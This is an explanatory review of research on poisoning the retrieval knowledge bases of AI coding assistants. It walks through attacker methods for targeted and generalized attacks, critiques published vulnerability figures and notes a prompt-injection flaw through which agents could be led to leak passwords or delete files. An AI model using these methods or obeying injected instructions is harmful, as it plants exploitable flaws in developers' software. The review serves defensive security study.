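# Poisoning the retrieval knowledge bases of code-generating language models: targeted and generalized attacks

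## How code assistants use retrieved examples, and how an attacker reaches them

In retrieval-augmented code generation, a large language model writes code using a developer's request and code or text that a *retriever* finds in an external *knowledge base*. Without retrieval, the model may write code that looks plausible but does not compile, or that has nothing to do with the project. A relevant example in the prompt makes both problems less likely.

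Anyone who can add an entry to the knowledge base can get text into the model's prompt without access to the model itself. If the entry is working code with a security flaw, the model may reproduce the flaw in the code it gives the developer. Planting such entries is called *knowledge-base poisoning*. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the first broad set of experiments on it in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. With one model, CodeLlama, planting one example per request raised the share of generated programs that were vulnerable from 29 to 48 per cent.

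### One request, from query to code

*Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces its defence, CodeGuarder, with a small case in C. A developer asks for a function that takes an array of task records and prints each task's name and status into a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory. The retriever uses this request as its query, scores the entries in the knowledge base against it, and returns the closest one, a function that prints a process number into a file path. The assistant puts this function into the prompt as a reference example, next to the developer's request, and the model (GPT-4o here) writes the new function.

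The retrieved example builds its text with the C function `sprintf`, and GPT-4o did the same. The safer choice was `snprintf`. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, use the same pair of functions in a logging routine with a 256-byte buffer, and the whole difference fits in two lines:

```c
char buffer[256];
sprintf(buffer, "User input: %s", text);                    /* no limit */
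snprintf(buffer, sizeof(buffer), "User input: %s", text);   /* stops at 256 bytes */
```

The fixed words take up 12 bytes and the end-of-text marker takes one, which leaves room for 243 characters of input. If the input is longer, `sprintf` keeps writing into the memory past the end of the buffer. That can crash the program, and it sometimes lets someone who controls the input take over the program. `snprintf` receives the size of the buffer and cuts the text to fit. The two lines do the same thing for any input that fits, so a developer who tries the function on a few ordinary names will notice nothing wrong. When Lin, Wang and their co-authors added a warning about `sprintf` to the prompt, GPT-4o wrote `snprintf`.

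Many systems put a second selection step, a *re-ranker*, between the retriever and the model. Gadey and colleagues write the whole pipeline for a query $q$ and a knowledge base $C$ as

$$R_q = \text{Retrieve}(q, C, K), \qquad E_q = \text{Rerank}(q, R_q, k), \qquad y = \text{LLM}(q, E_q).$$

The retriever quickly picks $K$ candidates. The re-ranker then evaluates each candidate together with the query, which is slower but more exact, and keeps the best $k$. Only those go to the model, which generates the code $y$. A poisoner changes only $C$. A planted entry does harm only if it gets through every selection step and the model then reproduces its flaw instead of ignoring or repairing it.

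### Matching by words and matching by meaning

Sparse retrievers compare words. The usual one, BM25, gives an entry a high score when the query's words occur often in it. Dense retrievers use a neural network to turn the query and every entry into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers placed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. They rank entries by their cosine similarity to the query, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For the request above, BM25 would give high scores to entries containing "task", "status" and "buffer". A dense retriever can also find a function that does a similar job under different names.

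Dense retrievers can be much better than BM25 at code search. Lin and colleagues tested BM25 and a dense retriever, JINA, on descriptions of functions whose correct code was in the store. JINA ranked the right function first for 79 per cent of the descriptions, and BM25 did so for 14 per cent. BM25 probably had few shared words to match, because the queries were English sentences and the entries were code. A retriever that is better at finding suitable code also poses a security risk, because it is better at finding planted code that looks suitable.

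### What the knowledge base holds

A knowledge base can contain code snippets, examples of how to call a library, whole project files, documentation, and patches for old flaws. The one in the 2025 poisoning study contained functions from ReposVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities in C, C++, Java and Python that pairs each flawed function with its repaired version. The researchers filled the clean knowledge base with about 12,000 repaired functions and set aside the flawed ones for the attacker to use.

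Some systems add a *security knowledge base*, a separate store of known flaws and their fixes. Each entry in CodeGuarder's knowledge base records what the flawed function was for, why it was unsafe and how its maintainers repaired it, so the system can look up advice by what the new code has to do.

Such entries use terms from two public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) numbers kinds of flaw, such as CWE-120 for the unbounded write with `sprintf` and CWE-89 for SQL injection, where user input becomes part of a database command. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) numbers individual flaws in particular products. For example, NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in versions up to 2.1.2 of Context7, a server that delivers documentation to coding assistants. VulnCheck's *Context7 Prompt Injection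 via Custom AI Instructions* classifies the same flaw as CWE-1427, failure to neutralise input that goes into a language model's prompt.

### How assistants search in practice

In most of the experiments, the system searches a prebuilt index of the knowledge base once per request and adds the top result or the top few to the prompt. Commercial assistants in 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how closely they match this design.

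GitHub Copilot comes fairly close. According to GitHub, Copilot Chat and the Copilot cloud agent search by meaning in an index that GitHub builds automatically for each repository. But Visual Studio Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* describes agents that also use grep (a search for exact text or patterns), trace where the code uses a given function, read whole files, and search again if the first results fall short. Copilot's coding agent did not get search by meaning until March 2026, and GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that tasks then took only 2 per cent less time at the same quality. GitLab's *Semantic Code Search* describes a similar embedding search, which GitLab's own agents and other AI platforms can call as a tool.

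Cursor, a popular AI code editor, has moved away from indexing codebases. According to its older documentation, the index could help answer "where do we handle authentication?" even if the relevant file never contained that word. In the forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor's staff said they were winding the index down because recent models had become so good with grep that the older search no longer helped much. Claude Code works without an index. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases*, it reads files, runs grep and follows references on the developer's own machine.

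Documentation servers, such as Context7, are a third source. Context7 passes current library documentation to Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that it has more than 8 million downloads.

Results obtained with a dense retriever therefore apply best to tools like Copilot's and GitLab's. An agent that relies on grep will find a planted file only if the file contains the terms the agent searches for, and it may read a lot of surrounding code before writing anything. This could make poisoning harder, but it could also make it easier, because an attacker can guess common function names without knowing anything about embeddings. Neither the 2025 poisoning study nor *CodePoisonRAG* tests this.

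Products and experiments also search different code. A product's index mostly covers the developer's own project, where a stranger cannot simply add files, while the experiments search a large collection of other people's code. But Visual Studio Code also lets agents search other GitHub repositories, for instance to look something up in an upstream library, so public code can reach the prompt without passing through a curated knowledge base.

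### Routes into the store

Attackers reach knowledge bases mainly through public repositories and datasets. Gadey and colleagues model the attacker as an ordinary publisher or contributor who posts a flawed function publicly and never accesses the victim's system. The attack works only if someone who maintains a knowledge base adds that source and a developer later asks for something the function resembles. It also requires that nobody read the retrieved code closely before it goes into the prompt, which is a fair assumption for an automated pipeline.

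Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that an attacker can inflate a repository's popularity figures so that people gathering code for training pick it up. The same trick should work just as well on people gathering code for retrieval. Attackers can also tamper with documentation, as the Context7 flaw shows.

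It is unclear how often an attacker could get a flawed entry past a curator. In the 2025 poisoning study and in *CodePoisonRAG*, the researchers put the flawed entries into the store themselves, so their figures measure only what happens once an entry is in.

Plenty of flawed code gets into knowledge bases without an attacker. Lin, Wang and their co-authors examined the Java samples that call random-number functions in CodeSearchNet, a widely used dataset of open-source functions. Of these 841 samples, 684 (81.3 per cent) relied on weak randomness, meaning a generator whose output an observer may be able to predict. The count does not separate harmless uses, such as shuffling a playlist, from uses where weak randomness is a serious vulnerability, such as generating a password-reset token. Even so, an assistant that retrieves from this dataset to write a token generator will quite probably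 receive a bad example. Lin and colleagues therefore built CodeGuarder's test store from repaired code only, because with ordinary open-source code they could not have distinguished the effect of poisoning from existing flaws.

### Three neighbouring attacks

Poisoning training data changes the model's weights. In the attacks that Yan and colleagues study, the attacker controls a small part of the code that a developer uses to train or fine-tune a model, and the model learns to write unsafe code. In a backdoor attack, it does so only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt; in an attack without a trigger, it does so when given the targeted kind of task. Deleting the bad samples after training does not help, because the weights have already changed. Poisoning a knowledge base does not change the weights, and the model stops seeing a poisoned entry once the maintainer deletes it, although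 code already generated from that entry stays vulnerable.

*Prompt injection* works by giving the model instructions. In the Context7 case, an attacker could place commands in text that the server delivered with the documentation, and a connected agent could then send passwords to the attacker or delete the developer's files. A flawed code example contains no commands, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't detect it. The attack works because the model imitates relevant examples, which is the purpose of retrieving them.

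The third related kind of attack aims to plant *false facts*. Lin and colleagues contrast their work with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack whose goal is to make a question-answering system give wrong answers. In an attack on code, the poisoned entry has to lead the model to write a program that works but is unsafe, because a developer will throw away a program that gives wrong results, and the flaw with it. The 2025 poisoning study tests only indirectly whether the code works, by measuring how similar the text of each generated function is to a known good version, which is weak evidence that the program runs correctly.

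### Targeted and generalized poisoning

In *targeted poisoning*, the attacker plants entries chosen or built for requests they know or anticipate. In *generalized* (or intent-agnostic) *poisoning*, the attacker does not know the requests and plants entries meant to be retrieved for many of them. An attacker might learn the *programming intent*, meaning what the developer is going to ask for, from a project's public requirements or discussions of its code, or might guess that a web company will at some point need a login page.

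Knowledge comes in degrees, and the experiments grant the attacker different amounts of it.

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker might plant, in the running example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The exact request | The vulnerable function closest in meaning to the developer's sentence | Targeted |
| The task, but not the wording | A function that prints task records with `sprintf` | Targeted |
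| The library in use | Documentation for that library with an unsafe example | Between the two, usually counted as targeted |
| The contents of the knowledge base | Vulnerable counterparts of its most typical functions | Generalized |
| Neither requests nor contents | Unsafe versions of common string functions, chosen by guesswork | Generalized |

In the 2025 poisoning study's targeted setting (first row), the attacker has the query itself. In its generalized, or "intent-agnostic", setting (fourth row), the attacker has no queries but can examine the knowledge base, group similar functions, and plant flawed versions of the most typical ones. An outsider who cannot see a company's private knowledge base would be in the fifth row, and the fourth-row results may overstate that attacker's chances.

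*CodePoisonRAG* belongs in the second row. It distinguishes the anticipated task from the query the developer eventually types, and it assumes the attacker cannot see the store, the retriever, the model or the defences. Its targeted attacker therefore knows less about the system than the generalized attacker in the 2025 study, who can read the store.

### Measuring an attack

The *vulnerability rate* is the share of generated programs judged to contain a security flaw. In the 2025 poisoning study, it was already 18 to 29 per cent with a clean knowledge base, depending on the model and the retriever, so an attack's effect should be measured as the rise above that level. The study used a language model as the judge. When the researchers checked its verdicts by hand on 360 programs, its accuracy ranged from 72 per cent for C++ to 84 per cent for Python. That is accurate enough to show a large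 increase, but not to establish differences of a percentage point or two.

The *poisoned share of retrieved code* leaves the model out and looks only at the retriever. If $r$ is the number of examples retrieved for each request and $|V_q|$ is how many of those retrieved for request $q$ are vulnerable, the measure is the average over all requests $Q$:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{|V_q|}{r}$$

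With a single example per request, this measure, which Lin and colleagues call VRRC, is the fraction of requests that retrieve a bad example. Comparing it with the vulnerability rate helps show whether an attack failed because the retriever did not select the planted code or because the model did not copy the flaw.

The *security rate* is the share of generated programs in which a checker finds no flaw. The checker used to evaluate CodeGuarder is a rule-based detector from CyberSecEval, a benchmark of 1,916 coding tasks. Its stated precision is 96 per cent, meaning that 96 per cent of the programs it flags are flawed. Precision does not measure how many flawed programs the detector misses, so a program can pass and still be unsafe. Subtracting the security rate from 100 therefore does not give a vulnerability rate comparable with the figures from the 2025 poisoning study, which also used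 a different judge and different tasks.

Gadey and colleagues' *attack success rate* is stricter. It counts a request as a success only if the model receives the planted entry among its examples and its output contains the specific flaw the attacker chose. A model might have written that flaw anyway, so they also report how often it appears when a harmless counterpart replaces the planted entry.

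The last factor is the *poisoning budget*, the number of entries the attacker plants, which can refer to a single request or to the whole attack. In the tests of CodeGuarder, the targeted attacker plants five examples per request, while the generalized attacker plants 10 per cent of the whole knowledge base, or roughly 1,200 entries. A targeted attacker who wanted to cover a thousand different requests might therefore need as many as 5,000 entries. In the 2025 poisoning study, one planted entry amounts to 0.008 per cent of the store, but that figure also covers only one request. *CodePoisonRAG* gives the budget both ways, as one entry per task and as 85 entries, or 0.7 per cent of the store, for all 85 tasks.

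## Targeted poisoning: vulnerable examples chosen for a known request

An attacker who knows what a developer will ask for can plant existing vulnerable code instead of writing it. Public vulnerability datasets contain thousands of flawed functions, and the attacker can choose the ones closest to the request. The 2025 poisoning study tested this attack as Scenario I. The study gave the attacker the exact wording of each request, so the results describe an unusually well-informed attacker.

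### The dataset, the models and the attacker's choice

The study used 12,053 pairs of flawed and repaired functions from ReposVul, each with a request describing what the function does. A language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the requests after reading the functions. The researchers reviewed 100 requests per language and found that 86 per cent described the function accurately. The clean knowledge base held all the repaired functions, so it contained a correct answer to every request.

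Four models wrote the code: the general-purpose GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, and CodeLlama-13B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B, which specialise in programming. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so a model given the same prompt twice should write nearly the same code. Unless stated otherwise, each prompt contained one example, retrieved by either JINA, a dense retriever, or BM25, a sparse one.

Let $C$ be the clean store and $U$ the attacker's collection of flawed functions. For a request $q$ and a budget of $m$ entries, the attacker wants the planted set $P$ that makes a vulnerable program most likely:

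$$\max_{P \subset U,\; |P| = m} \Pr\big[\,\text{the code } \text{LLM}(q, \text{Retrieve}(q, C \cup P, 1)) \text{ is vulnerable}\,\big]$$

The attacker cannot calculate this, because they have no access to the retriever and cannot send it test queries. They use a substitute. A separate embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, turns the request and every flawed function into embeddings $f_q$ and $f_u$, and the attacker plants the $m$ functions with the highest cosine similarity to the request:

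$$P_q = \operatorname{top\text{-}m}_{u \in U} \cos(f_q, f_u)$$

This rule covers only the retrieval half of the objective. It does not account for how serious a function's flaw is or how likely a model is to copy it.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

The generated programs were standalone functions that were hard to compile, which ruled out most automatic analysis tools, so the researchers used DeepSeek-V2.5 as the judge. They gave it the patch for a known flaw and the flaw's public description, and it summarised the unsafe pattern and the fix. It then checked the generated code for that pattern.

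The patterns for each program came from the flawed version of the requested function and from any vulnerable example that the retriever had put into the prompt. A program written from a planted example could therefore be checked against more patterns than one written from a clean example, which gives the judge an extra chance to find a flaw. This could inflate the measured effect of the attack, except where the planted example was the flawed version of the requested function, because both sources would then supply the same pattern.

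The manual check of 360 programs, which found the judge 72 to 84 per cent accurate, covered only code that GPT-4o wrote with JINA and five planted entries. The researchers also ran the judge on the flawed and repaired versions of all the functions in the dataset. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of the repaired C functions and 19 per cent of the repaired Java functions, with C++ and Python in between. It also missed 20 to 28 per cent of the flawed functions.

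Some of the "vulnerable" code from the clean store is therefore probably safe, but the baseline is unlikely to consist only of false alarms. Gadey and colleagues later gave CodeLlama repaired examples for 85 tasks and used a different judge, GLM-5.1, which detected the flaw being tested for in 25 of the programs, or 29 per cent. CodeLlama had the same rate in the 2025 study with JINA and a clean store, although the tasks and the definition of a flaw differed.

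### Results for zero to nine planted entries

The table gives the percentage vulnerability rate for each number of planted entries per request. The "poisoned share" rows show how often the single retrieved example was vulnerable.

| Retriever | Model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JINA | GPT-4o | 26 | 42 | 45 | 45 | 47 | 47 |
| JINA | Llama-3 | 18 | 34 | 36 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
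| JINA | CodeLlama | 29 | 48 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| JINA | DeepSeek-Coder | 25 | 44 | 47 | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| JINA | Poisoned share | 0 | 38 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| BM25 | GPT-4o | 27 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 34 | 33 |
| BM25 | Llama-3 | 22 | 28 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| BM25 | CodeLlama | 27 | 33 | 35 | 35 | 37 | 37 |
| BM25 | DeepSeek-Coder | 28 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| BM25 | Poisoned share | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

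With JINA, one planted entry raised the vulnerability rate by 16 to 19 percentage points. Eight more entries added only another 3 to 6 points.

The study's best-known result is CodeLlama's 48 per cent vulnerability rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite it as evidence that a single poisoned sample can lead to 48 per cent of generated code containing vulnerabilities. Gadey and colleagues give 48 per cent, apparently the same figure, as the earlier attack's average success rate. Both descriptions overstate the attack. CodeLlama's rate was already 29 per cent with the clean store, so the attack added 19 percentage points. "A single sample" also means one for each request. The researchers tested each request against a store that contained only the entries planted for that request, so the figure summarises thousands of small attacks rather than one poisoned file's effect on all the generated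 code.

The researchers also conclude that code-specialised models are more susceptible than general-purpose ones. Specialised models may copy flaws somewhat more readily, but most of the difference between CodeLlama and Llama-3 existed before the attack. In the final column for JINA, CodeLlama is 16 points above Llama-3, up from 11 points before any vulnerable examples were planted. The increases are fairly similar across models: 19 points for Llama-3, 21 for GPT-4o, 24 for CodeLlama and 25 for DeepSeek-Coder.

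### Why one entry does most of the work

A prompt with room for one example can include only one planted function, however many are in the knowledge base. Adding a second or third helps the attacker only if the retriever selects it after passing over the earlier ones. The added functions also match the request less closely, since the attacker has already used the closest match.

The design of the dataset probably explains why the poisoned share stops at around 40 per cent. For most requests, the closest function in the attacker's collection is likely to be the flawed version of the function requested. The repaired version is also in the store, and the two may differ by only a line or so. With a clean store, JINA ranked the right function first for 79 per cent of requests. If it ranked the flawed version first for half of those requests, the poisoned share would be about 39.5 per cent, close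 to the 38 per cent measured with one entry.

Another of the researchers' measurements supports this explanation, although they do not offer it themselves. They compared the generated code with the repaired function using CrystalBLEU, which measures how much text two programs share beyond what most code has in common. When the attacker planted one entry, GPT-4o's score with JINA stayed at 0.75, and CodeLlama's fell only from 0.77 to 0.75. The scores should have dropped further if more than a third of the prompts had contained an unrelated function. They could have stayed stable because the planted code was almost identical to the code it displaced, although the researchers take the stability as a sign that poisoning leaves performance intact.

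A real attacker could often make the same substitution, because when a project repairs a function, the old version usually remains in the public history and in other people's copies. But developers mostly ask for code that does not exist yet, and the knowledge base will then contain only loosely related functions. A planted entry written for the task might outrank these more easily than it outranked the entries in this experiment, but one copied from another project might not fit the request at all.

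A model that retrieves a flawed example also may not write flawed code. With one entry, CodeLlama's increase of 19 points is half the poisoned share of 38 per cent, and GPT-4o's increase of 16 points is about 42 per cent of it. In the other cases, the model may have avoided the flaw, the judge may have missed it, or the judge may have flagged that model's program even with a clean example.

### Why BM25 blunts the attack

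With BM25, the attacker got a planted function into only 5 to 7 per cent of the prompts. The researchers put this down to a mismatch between the retriever and the attacker's embedding model, which picks functions by meaning. Those functions may share few words with the request.

BM25 also ranked the right function first for only 14 per cent of requests in the clean store. If it chose evenly between flawed and repaired twins, the share would be about 7 per cent, again close to the measured one. BM25 protected the model mostly by failing to find useful code, whether planted or clean. With a clean store, code generated using BM25 had a CrystalBLEU score of 0.16 to 0.24, compared with 0.60 to 0.77 using JINA, so switching to BM25 for security would lose much of the benefit of retrieving examples.

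An attacker who suspected that the system used BM25 could choose entries by shared words instead. The researchers did not test this strategy, so these results do not show that sparse retrieval resists a determined attacker.

### An arithmetic check on the BM25 results

When a prompt contains one example, the poisoned share should put a ceiling on the attack's effect. Suppose that planting entries changes nothing for the requests that still retrieve a clean example: the model sees the same prompt, writes the same code and gets the same verdict. Only the other requests can then add to the vulnerability rate, and each can add at most one vulnerable program. Writing $\text{VR}_m$ for the vulnerability rate with $m$ planted entries and $\text{VRRC}_m$ for the poisoned share,

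$$\text{VR}_m - \text{VR}_0 \le \text{VRRC}_m.$$

The JINA results stay well within this limit. With BM25 and nine planted entries, however, Llama-3's vulnerability rate rose by 11 points and CodeLlama's by 10, although only 7 per cent of each model's prompts contained a vulnerable example (calculated). Rounding can account for at most 1.5 points of each gap.

Judge noise is one possible explanation for the gaps. When Gadey and colleagues used two models to judge the same set of programs written by Qwen 3.5 9B, the attack success rate was 80 per cent with one judge and 100 per cent with the other. But random errors in the verdicts should largely cancel out over 12,053 requests, where the standard error of a vulnerability rate is about 0.4 points (arithmetic). The judge would have to have been consistently stricter in the poisoned runs than in the clean one to produce gaps this large.

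Planting entries can also change which clean example BM25 retrieves, and this might change the generated code. BM25 gives more weight to words that few entries contain and adjusts for average entry length, so every addition slightly alters scores across the store. Nine additions to a store of 12,053 should alter very few rankings, though, and there is no obvious reason why the new clean examples would be worse than the old ones.

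Neither cause looks large enough to explain the discrepancy. The safest reading is that the attack had a small effect with BM25, probably smaller than the increases in the table. The JINA increases of 16 to 19 points could contain a similar error of a few points, but it would not eliminate them.

### More examples, other languages and kinds of flaw

The researchers also varied several other conditions while keeping the number of planted entries at five. Putting three retrieved examples into the prompt instead of one raised the average vulnerability rate from 46 to 49 per cent with JINA and from 33 to 34 per cent with BM25. Llama-3's rate rose most, from 37 to 42 per cent with JINA. The share of retrieved examples that were poisoned rose from 41 to 44 per cent with JINA, so on average about 1.3 of the three examples were vulnerable, and the extra clean ones evidently did not offset their effect.

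With JINA, average vulnerability rates differed little between programming languages: 45 per cent for C and Python, 46 for Java and 47 for C++. The one-point gap between Java and C++ is weak support for the study's conclusion that Java is more resistant. With BM25, the rates varied more, from 30 per cent for C to 42 for C++. The study reports these rates without clean-store rates for the same languages, so they can't be used to tell in which language the attack raised the rate most.

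The same problem affects the breakdown by kind of flaw, which covers only requests that retrieved a vulnerable example. Cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), where a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted command, had the highest rate among ten major categories, at 79 per cent. Unrestricted upload of dangerous files (CWE-434) had the lowest, at 36 per cent. Models may copy cross-site request forgery flaws more readily, or they may produce them more often regardless of the example retrieved.

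### Does a closer match make copying more likely?

The researchers sorted the retrieved examples by their cosine similarity to the request, combining the results for JINA and BM25. The average vulnerability rate of the generated code rose steadily with similarity:

| Similarity of example to request | Vulnerability rate (%) | Poisoned share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 28 | 8 |
| 20% to below 40% | 32 | 9 |
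| 40% to below 60% | 35 | 14 |
| 60% to below 80% | 42 | 28 |
| 80% and above | 53 | 42 |

They suggest that when an example fits the request well, a model follows it more closely and so copies its flaws more often. That is plausible, but the share of poisoned examples rises across the same bands, so code in the top band may be vulnerable more often because more of the examples there are poisoned.

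A rough calculation suggests that the poisoned share could account for most of the pattern. If the vulnerability rate depended only on the share and rose in a straight line from the lowest band to the highest, it would be about 43 per cent in the band with a 28 per cent share, where the measured rate is 42 per cent. For the two bands below that one, the calculated rates are about three points lower than the measured rates.

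The researchers' similarity measure makes the two effects even harder to separate. They used text-embedding-3-large to avoid favouring either retriever, but the attacker had used the same model to choose the planted functions, so those functions were bound to cluster in the upper similarity bands. A fairer test would compare close and loose matches only among requests that retrieved a planted function.

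This affects one of the researchers' proposed defences, which is to use the second most similar example, or a random one of the closest few, instead of the top result. If the top two results are usually the flawed and repaired versions of the same function, in either order, taking the second is no safer than taking the first. Choosing randomly between those two would have the same weakness, and choosing from more results would often give the model a less useful example.

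### Later models

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would copy a planted flaw. Later tests have produced mixed results.

*SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, tested models on prompts that had identical instructions but contained either vulnerable code or its patched version. The models did not reproduce vulnerabilities less often when they saw the patched code. *SoK* concludes that modern models resist copying flaws from a single example. If that holds for retrieved code, the one-example attack would have little effect on newer models.

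*CodePoisonRAG* is evidence against such a general conclusion, since Qwen 3.5 9B, a newer but small model, reproduced most of the flaws in purpose-built entries. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 40 per cent of the code from GPT-4o and DeepSeek was vulnerable in targeted cases, although the attacker also tampered with the retriever.

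*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) provides the most recent evidence, comparing frontier agents working in existing projects with insecure code and the same agents working with secure code. The security of what they wrote differed by an average of 7.8 per cent for web back ends and 35.4 per cent for C and C++ repositories. The agents could identify the flaw in at least 64.2 per cent of cases and still used the vulnerable pattern. When asked separately, they gave the style of the existing code as a main reason. Telling them to be careful about existing code narrowed the gap but also reduced the benefit of surrounding secure code.

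These findings may be compatible with the result in *SoK*. It makes more sense for an agent to follow the conventions of the project it is working on than to imitate one isolated example. A function retrieved from an outside store falls between these cases, and repeating Scenario I with current models would show whether they treat it more like project code or like an isolated example.

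## Generalized poisoning: vulnerable examples spread over common functions

An attacker who doesn't know what developers will ask for can still expect many of them to ask for common functions. In Scenario II of the 2025 poisoning study, the attacker therefore plants vulnerable versions of the most typical functions in the knowledge base. The dataset, models, retrievers and judge are the same as in the targeted experiment, but the two scenarios count the attacker's budget differently, which greatly affects any comparison of their budgets.

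In the targeted attack, every request has its own planted set. Here a single set $P$ has to serve all the requests $Q$:

$$\max_{P \subset U}\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \Pr\big[\,\text{the code } \text{LLM}(q, \text{Retrieve}(q, C \cup P, 1)) \text{ is vulnerable}\,\big]$$

The attacker cannot solve this without knowing $Q$, so they use the contents of the store as a guide to what developers will request.

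### From groups of functions to planted entries

The attacker first embeds every function in the clean store with text-embedding-3-large, the same external model the targeted attacker uses. The k-means algorithm then sorts the functions into groups. It starts with a chosen number of provisional centres, assigns each function to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its functions, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Functions that do similar things should end up in the same group.

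Next, the attacker chooses a poisoning proportion $p$. From a group of $n_i$ functions, they select the $\lfloor p \cdot n_i \rfloor$ closest to the centre, where the brackets mean rounding down. For each selected function $c$, they search their collection $U$ of vulnerable code for the closest match and plant it:

$$v(c) = \arg\max_{u \in U} \cos(f_u, f_c)$$

The clean functions stay in the store. A proportion of 100 per cent therefore means one planted entry for every clean one, which makes half the store vulnerable. At 20 per cent, one entry in six is vulnerable.

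Suppose k-means has split a store of ten functions into a cluster of six that build text and a cluster of four that open files. The attacker sets the proportion at 40 per cent. The table shows the five functions nearest the two cluster centres, and the other five lie further out.

| Function in the store | Group | Distance from centre | Closest vulnerable function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a log line | Text | 0.1 | Logger that uses `sprintf` |
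| Format a task record | Text | 0.2 | Logger that uses `sprintf` |
| Join two names | Text | 0.4 | Not needed |
| Open a file by name | Files | 0.1 | File opener that accepts any path |
| Open an archive | Files | 0.3 | Not needed |

Forty per cent of six is 2.4, so the attacker rounds down and selects two text functions. Forty per cent of four is 1.6, so they select one file function. Both text functions have the same closest match, so the attacker has only two different entries to plant. A developer who asks for a function that logs a user name may now get the `sprintf` logger as an example, though one who asks for a function that opens an archive will probably still get clean code.

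The attacker also has to choose the number of groups. Lin and colleagues used the *elbow method*, which involves running k-means with more and more groups, plotting how tightly the functions sit around their centres, and choosing the number where the curve bends. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that this method has very little theoretical support and easily leads to poor conclusions, and that k-means always returns the requested number of groups, whether or not the data contain any. Lin and colleagues don't report how many groups they used. At 100 per cent the number makes no difference, because the attacker selects every function, and the results below suggest it made little difference at lower proportions with JINA.

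### Results from 20 to 100 per cent

The table gives vulnerability rates in per cent, with one retrieved example in each prompt.

| Retriever | Model | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JINA | GPT-4o | 26 | 32 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 47 |
| JINA | Llama-3 | 18 | 28 | 32 | 35 | 37 | 38 |
| JINA | CodeLlama | 29 | 36 | 40 | 44 | 47 | 52 |
| JINA | DeepSeek-Coder | 25 | 32 | 38 | 42 | 44 | 50 |
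| JINA | Poisoned share | 0 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 35 | 42 |
| BM25 | GPT-4o | 27 | 29 | 32 | 34 | 35 | 37 |
| BM25 | Llama-3 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| BM25 | CodeLlama | 27 | 35 | 36 | 40 | 43 | 45 |
| BM25 | DeepSeek-Coder | 28 | 31 | 33 | 36 | 38 | 43 |
| BM25 | Poisoned share | 0 | 6 | 12 | 17 | 25 | 43 |

With JINA and a proportion of 20 per cent, 9 per cent of requests retrieved a vulnerable example, and CodeLlama's vulnerability rate rose from 29 to 36 per cent. At a proportion of 100 per cent, 42 per cent of requests retrieved a vulnerable example and CodeLlama's vulnerability rate was 52 per cent, almost exactly the same as in the targeted attack with nine entries per request.

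The increases at 20 per cent look too large. With JINA, CodeLlama's rate rose by 7 points although only 9 per cent of its prompts contained a vulnerable example, so nearly four in five of those examples would have had to lead to an additional vulnerable program. At 100 per cent, the ratio was a little over one in two. With BM25 at 20 per cent, CodeLlama's rate rose by 8 points although only 6 per cent of its prompts were poisoned. As with the targeted attack, the rise should not exceed the poisoned share, and rounding cannot explain the whole gap. If about half the vulnerable examples led to an additional vulnerable program, the rise with JINA at 20 per cent would be 4 or 5 points. The poisoned share doesn't depend on the judge, so it is a safer basis for comparing the two attacks.

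### Do typical functions reach more requests?

The attack assumes that typical functions are retrieved more often than unusual ones. If so, the first entries planted should have the most effect, and the poisoned share should rise quickly and then level off.

With JINA it rose almost linearly, by 9, 9, 9, 8 and 7 points with each successive 20 per cent of entries. The most central fifth of the functions therefore contributed 9 of the final 42 points, only slightly more than a fifth. Choosing functions at random might have worked nearly as well, but the study has no random attack for comparison.

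The matching pairs in the dataset probably explain the straight line. The closest match for a selected function is usually its own flawed version, so poisoning at 20 per cent means planting the flawed versions of a fifth of the functions. Each request is for one particular function, so the store will contain the flawed version of that function for about a fifth of requests, and JINA will rank it first in somewhat under half of those cases. Choosing central functions helps the attack only if they are also retrieved for requests for neighbouring functions, and JINA is good enough at finding the right function that this seldom happens.

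Li and colleagues compared clustering with random selection. They planted ten vulnerable functions and measured how often one ranked first in the results for requests containing the word "file". This happened for 17.6 per cent of the requests when they chose the functions by clustering, 10.4 per cent when they chose at random, and 13.0 per cent when they chose the shortest functions. But they had also tampered with the retriever so that it favoured planted code containing a hidden trigger word. One entry could then come up for many unrelated requests, and a typical function would be most useful in that situation. Their result is therefore weak evidence that clustering helps when the retriever has not been tampered with.

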